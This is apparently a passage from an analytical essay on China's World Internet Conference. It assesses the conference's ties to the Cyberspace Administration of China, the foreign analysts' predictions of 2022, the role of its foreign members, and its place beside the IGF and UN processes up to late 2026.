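At ICANN, the board makes the decisions and governments advise it. Under the 2019 document, governments make the decisions, with advice from companies and social organizations. The two words are therefore compatible as descriptions of who attends, since the same groups are present in both systems, but not of who decides.

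This division of roles also helps explain why the editorial called the WIC a "victory for multilateralism" even though no state has joined it. The WIC is a non-governmental organization, so under the 2019 scheme it would support the intergovernmental ones, with experts and companies developing ideas at the WIC and states adopting rules at the UN. Cheng (2022), a law professor at Zhejiang University writing for CGTN, described a similar role in *International synergy in cyberspace governance*. Cheng expected the WIC to give scholars and practitioners a place to "work out feasible mechanisms" for governing cyberspace, and linked this to China's proposal for an international order within the framework of the UN.

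China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since been more open about placing states above other participants in digital governance. The ministry's *China’s Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023) assigns rule-making to states under the UN and gives companies, technical communities and civil organizations a part "commensurate with their roles and responsibilities". Its *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (July 2026) supports "the leading role of the government and participation of all stakeholders" and adds that private-sector governance should not replace governance by states.

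## What foreign analysts expected, and what has happened since

Foreign analysts who wrote about the WIC in 2022 expected it to serve the Chinese government, and did not share the official view that it would benefit the world. They disagreed about how it would serve the government and how successful it would be.

### The predictions of 2022

In the week of the founding ceremony, David Bandurski wrote for the China Media Project, which he directs, that the CAC would "in all likelihood" run the Secretariat from within, because the Communist Party typically works that way. The WIC would then be independent only in appearance, and in practice "a limb of the Party's formal external propaganda apparatus".

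He expected Chinese managers and experts to fill the committees, along with "unwitting foreign faces" who would make the organization look representative. These foreigners would tell themselves they were lobbying and networking in a market too large to ignore, while the Party used them as "token supporters". He feared that if China's standards gained acceptance abroad, the Party could dismiss criticism of its censorship and surveillance. He wanted outsiders to watch who joined and hold them responsible, and suggested starting a "WIC Hall of Shame".

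In a commentary for Brookings, the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis argued that Beijing hoped the WIC would displace the existing multistakeholder bodies. He thought this was unlikely in the short term, because no Chinese internet institution had much influence on policy abroad and China itself still relied on ICANN, the IGF and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. He also thought such a body could succeed only if it included campaigners and other non-governmental groups, whom the conference's organizers had neither invited nor welcomed.

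But Komaitis did not think the existing system was safe. The IGF had mostly failed to produce tangible policy outcomes, which gave China an opening. He expected the United Nations' twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20), due in 2025, to determine whether the multistakeholder model would survive. He also warned that, even without the WIC, China could undermine the open internet by exporting surveillance technology, networks and regulation.

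In *Chinese Discourse Power*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Thibaut (2022) called the WIC China's most significant effort to spread its norms of digital governance. "Discourse power" is a Chinese term for the ability to set the agenda and define what counts as normal. It requires a coherent message and an audience willing to accept it. Thibaut argued that China gains from a country's support for cyber sovereignty whatever the country's motives, and that governments often came to Wuzhen to arrange deals on digital infrastructure. But Thibaut also found cyber sovereignty too vague to give even sympathetic countries a concrete policy.

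Thibaut's report came out in August 2022 but describes the WIC as an annual event that the CAC hosts. It is therefore more useful as a source on the purpose of the Wuzhen Summit than on the new organization.

### Independence from the Chinese state

The WIC's leadership has hardly changed since the founding. *Main Forum of the 2026 Wuzhen Summit Held* (Lu Le, 2026), a November report for the news site Zhejiang Online, lists Zhuang as deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department, director of the CAC and chair of the WIC. The Publicity Department is the Party's propaganda department, so the WIC's chair has a senior post in the apparatus that Bandurski was writing about. Ren Xianliang, who had also come from the CAC, was still secretary-general when the summit closed on 5 November 2026, according to *2026 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit Closes* (Liu, Wu and Xu, 2026). Francis Gurry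 was still vice-chair in January 2026.

Zhuang also chairs the Council's meetings. At its eighth session, in Wuzhen on 6 November 2025, the Council adopted the annual work report, set up committees on cultural heritage and e-commerce, confirmed new leaders for the AI committee and approved a list of new members. China Daily's announcement names no participant except Zhuang and mentions no votes or objections. This is weak evidence of how the Council works, since organizations seldom publicize their disagreements. The Council was due to meet again at the 2026 summit, according to China.com.cn's *2026 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit* (2026). The Council probably adopted the 2026 annual report and 2027 work plan there, although Liu, Wu and Xu do not say which body did.

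The CAC's other leaders also take an interest in the WIC. Four of its deputy directors joined Zhuang at the WIC's New Year reception in Beijing on 29 December 2025, where he set out what he expected of the organization in the coming year, according to China Daily (2025). About 300 people attended, including diplomats and members. One or two regulators would have been normal at an event that size, but five is a lot for an organization that the CAC does not formally belong to.

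At the summit, the CAC has kept some of its old role as a host. It hosted at least two of the 27 forums in 2026:

- **Data governance.** The CAC's co-hosts were the National Data Group, a Chinese company, and the World Data Organization, whose chair is the Chinese computer scientist Tan Tieniu. A centre under the CAC was among the supporting organizers, according to Guangming Online's *Data Governance Forum Held at the 2026 Wuzhen Summit* (2026).
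- **Cooperation in cyberspace.** The CAC hosted this forum with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as Guangming Online's *Global Governance Initiative Forum on Cyberspace Cooperation Held* (2026) shows. Its theme came from the Global Governance Initiative, a Chinese foreign policy programme.

A deputy director of the CAC spoke at each.

The summit's main publications also come from the state. Since 2017 the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute under the CAC, has led the writing of two yearly "blue books", one on the internet in China and one on the internet worldwide. Xinhua's *Blue Books on Internet Development in China and the World Released* (2026) describes them as important research results of the World Internet Conference. The 2026 volume on China takes Xi's thinking on building the country into a cyber power as its "scientific guide", which is normal for a Chinese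 government institute but odd for an international membership organization.

Some evidence points the other way, since GSMA had a seat on the first Council and Gurry has had no career in the Chinese state. Bandurski's claim about the Secretariat, taken literally, also remains unproven, because published accounts do not show who employs or pays its staff. But the director of the CAC chairs the Council above the Secretariat, so whether the Secretariat is formally part of the CAC makes little practical difference.

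Government policy has also become more prominent at the summit. Published summaries of Xi's July 2022 letter did not mention cyber sovereignty. Lu Le reported that Zhuang called for full respect for every country's cyber sovereignty at the main forum in 2026. China's premier, Li Qiang, had given the keynote that morning, according to *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026), a Xinhua report. Bandurski had correctly expected the organization to become a permanent base for promoting the Party's agenda on cyberspace.

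### What foreign membership amounts to

According to its website, the World Internet Conference has 190 members from around 40 countries, up from about 100 members from nearly 20 countries at its founding. The current figures probably date from between the 2024 and 2025 summits, about three years after the founding, because the same page refers to eleven consecutive summits since 2014.

The total of 190 members does not show how many are foreign. With 40 countries represented, at least 39 members, or about a fifth, must come from outside China, but the other 151 could all be Chinese. The real share of foreign members is probably higher, since about half of the individual members in 2023 were foreign. The category for small foreign firms probably also accounts for some of the growth in the number of countries.

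The WIC's working groups show more clearly who does its work. An undated WIC roster for its AI safety and governance programme lists 24 member organizations. Only three are clearly foreign: the Arab ICT Organization, the Cloud Security Alliance and Sri Lanka's computer emergency response team. Nokia Shanghai Bell, a joint venture between Nokia and a Chinese partner, could count as a fourth. Foreigners are better represented among the programme's 12 invited experts, with two from Germany, one from Brazil and one from Mexico.

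The AI committee's leadership is also mainly Chinese. Its chief chair, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud and runs Zhejiang Lab, so he has ties to two of the WIC's six initial members. According to China Daily (2025), the committee appointed vice-chairs in November 2025 from four more WIC members, all Chinese: 360 Group, Ant Group, TMTpost and Keeson Technology.

Foreign members who explain their interest in the WIC usually talk about cooperation and access. Nii Quaynor values it for technical cooperation on AI security and governance, according to China Daily (2026). In the same article, Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, hoped the conference would keep connecting regions. He had just received one of its awards, but it is unclear from the article whether he or Smart Africa is a member. Gurry called the WIC an "incubator" for global governance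 and policy. In an earlier video for China Daily (2023), he hoped more specifically that it would become a global forum for discussing the internet's governance and social norms.

These remarks come from the WIC's own publicity, so they were likely to be favourable. Still, they make it hard to call such people "unwitting". Men as experienced as Gurry and Quaynor must know who chairs the organization. Bandurski's claim that foreigners lend it credibility is stronger, because it does not depend on what they know or why they joined. An African engineer can get useful technical help from the WIC while his name on its membership list makes it look more international.

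Companies get publicity as well as contacts. The 2026 Distinguished Contribution Award went to two individuals and 15 companies, including IBM and the WIC member AMD, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released*. The individuals were Wu Jianping, a Chinese internet pioneer, and Alain Aina, a leading figure in Africa's internet community.

Foreign members have some say, through Gurry, GSMA and the foreign experts who help lead some committee programmes. But no published account describes a foreign member changing a decision or blocking a proposal. The available record suggests that foreigners mostly attend events, advise and contribute to research, while Chinese officials and companies decide what the organization does.

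Foreign governments have become more visible at WIC events, even though they cannot join the organization. In July 2026, Ren chaired the first ministerial session at the WIC's Digital Silk Road forum in Xi'an. China Daily (2026) reported that ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries attended, including Bangladesh, Senegal, Cuba, Myanmar and Zambia. Ministers from nearly 20 countries also met at the Wuzhen Summit that November to discuss AI.

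Thibaut's emphasis on the developing world fits these meetings. The speakers whom Lu Le named at the summit's main forum included the head of Nicaragua's telecommunications regulator and the director general of WIPO, but nobody as prominent in business as Tim Cook or Sundar Pichai, who spoke in 2017. The summit had around 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions, compared with 2,100 from over 120 in 2022, when the count included online participants. The WIC is reaching more countries than before, although the largest American companies no longer send their chief executives.

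### Whether the WIC has displaced other bodies

*China's World Internet Conference 2022*, an analysis by the technology policy consultancy Access Partnership, noted that the first summit after the organization's founding had moved away from consumer technology towards policy and governance. The WIC needed to make this change if it was going to compete with the IGF.

The WIC's best-documented attempt to influence rules went through the United Nations. In April 2023, the WIC and 15 companies and institutions sent the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy five proposals for the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles that governments adopted in September 2024. According to the World Internet Conference's *WIC submits proposals for Global Digital Compact to UN* (2023), the proposals covered connectivity, data protection, discrimination and misleading content, AI regulation,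 and the digital commons.

The UN had suggested seven topics for the compact, and the WIC's list omits two of them, human rights online and how to avoid the fragmentation of the internet. China is most open to criticism on these two topics, since the Great Firewall restricts free expression and separates Chinese users from much of the global network. The WIC may have had other reasons for leaving them out, but an organization free of Chinese government influence would probably have addressed at least one of them.

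Other organizations could also make submissions, so the WIC was acting as one stakeholder among many. It did the same at the IGF's 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, where it hosted a forum on the digital divide. On 25 June, Ren met ICANN's chief executive, Kurtis Lindqvist, on the sidelines. Ren thanked ICANN for a decade of participation in Wuzhen, and the two men invited each other to their organizations' events.

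In the WIC's account, which China Daily published, Lindqvist also wanted closer cooperation "to advance the multi-stakeholder governance model of the internet". The WIC included this statement even though China's government wants to subordinate that model to states. ICANN may hope to draw Chinese participants further into the existing system, while the WIC gains recognition from an established institution. Both could succeed without displacing ICANN.

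WSIS+20, which Komaitis had named in advance as a test, was a more important one. The review ended in December 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. Governments made the IGF, which had depended on temporary mandates, a permanent UN forum. They also agreed that it should have a stable secretariat with suitable staff and resources, and asked the Secretary-General to propose how to fund it.

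In the same document, governments agreed that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". They called the IGF the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing it, which is close to the role Gurry had hoped the WIC would acquire. The section on internet governance does not mention the WIC, but it takes note of guidelines from NETmundial+10, a 2024 successor to the Brazilian conference whose outcome China refused to sign ten years earlier.

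Digital Watch's summary of the meeting, *Afternoon session*, describes disagreements over multistakeholder governance and state sovereignty. Governments still adopted the document by consensus, so China did not force a vote against a permanent IGF. Supporters of the multilateral model kept some of the language they wanted. The document says that participants should act "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities", which closely resembles the wording China's foreign ministry uses when it reserves rule-making for states. It also asks the IGF to set up a dialogue among governments in which all other stakeholders can take part.

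Komaitis was therefore right that the WIC would not displace the IGF in the short term. His view that Beijing wanted it to is harder to confirm. The Chinese government says the UN should be the main channel for governing cyberspace, and the WIC has worked through the UN's processes since 2023. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which hosts the IGF's secretariat, was a named supporter of the 2026 Wuzhen Summit, so it evidently does not treat the two as rivals. China seems more likely to want the WIC as an additional place to build support, particularly among developing countries, for positions that its diplomats then defend at the UN. Those countries will have votes in the next high-level review, due in 2035.

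### AI as a test of influence

The WIC has tried harder in AI than in any other field to produce ideas for others to use. Its AI committee had more than 190 experts by November 2025, according to China Daily, and runs programmes on standards, industry, and safety and governance. The WIC lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as the safety programme's two leads. At the November 2026 summit, the WIC released a report on the risks and governance of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals. Neither Science and Technology Daily nor Liu and colleagues name a government, company or standards body outside the WIC that has adopted either document. Both were only a month old in early December 2026, so this is not yet a sign of failure. The WIC could also have influence through its experts,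 since Zeng and two of the programme's invited experts, Zhang Linghan and Jimena Viveros, have served on the UN's advisory body on AI. But it would be hard to trace their UN work back to the WIC, and governments have meanwhile set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI within the UN.
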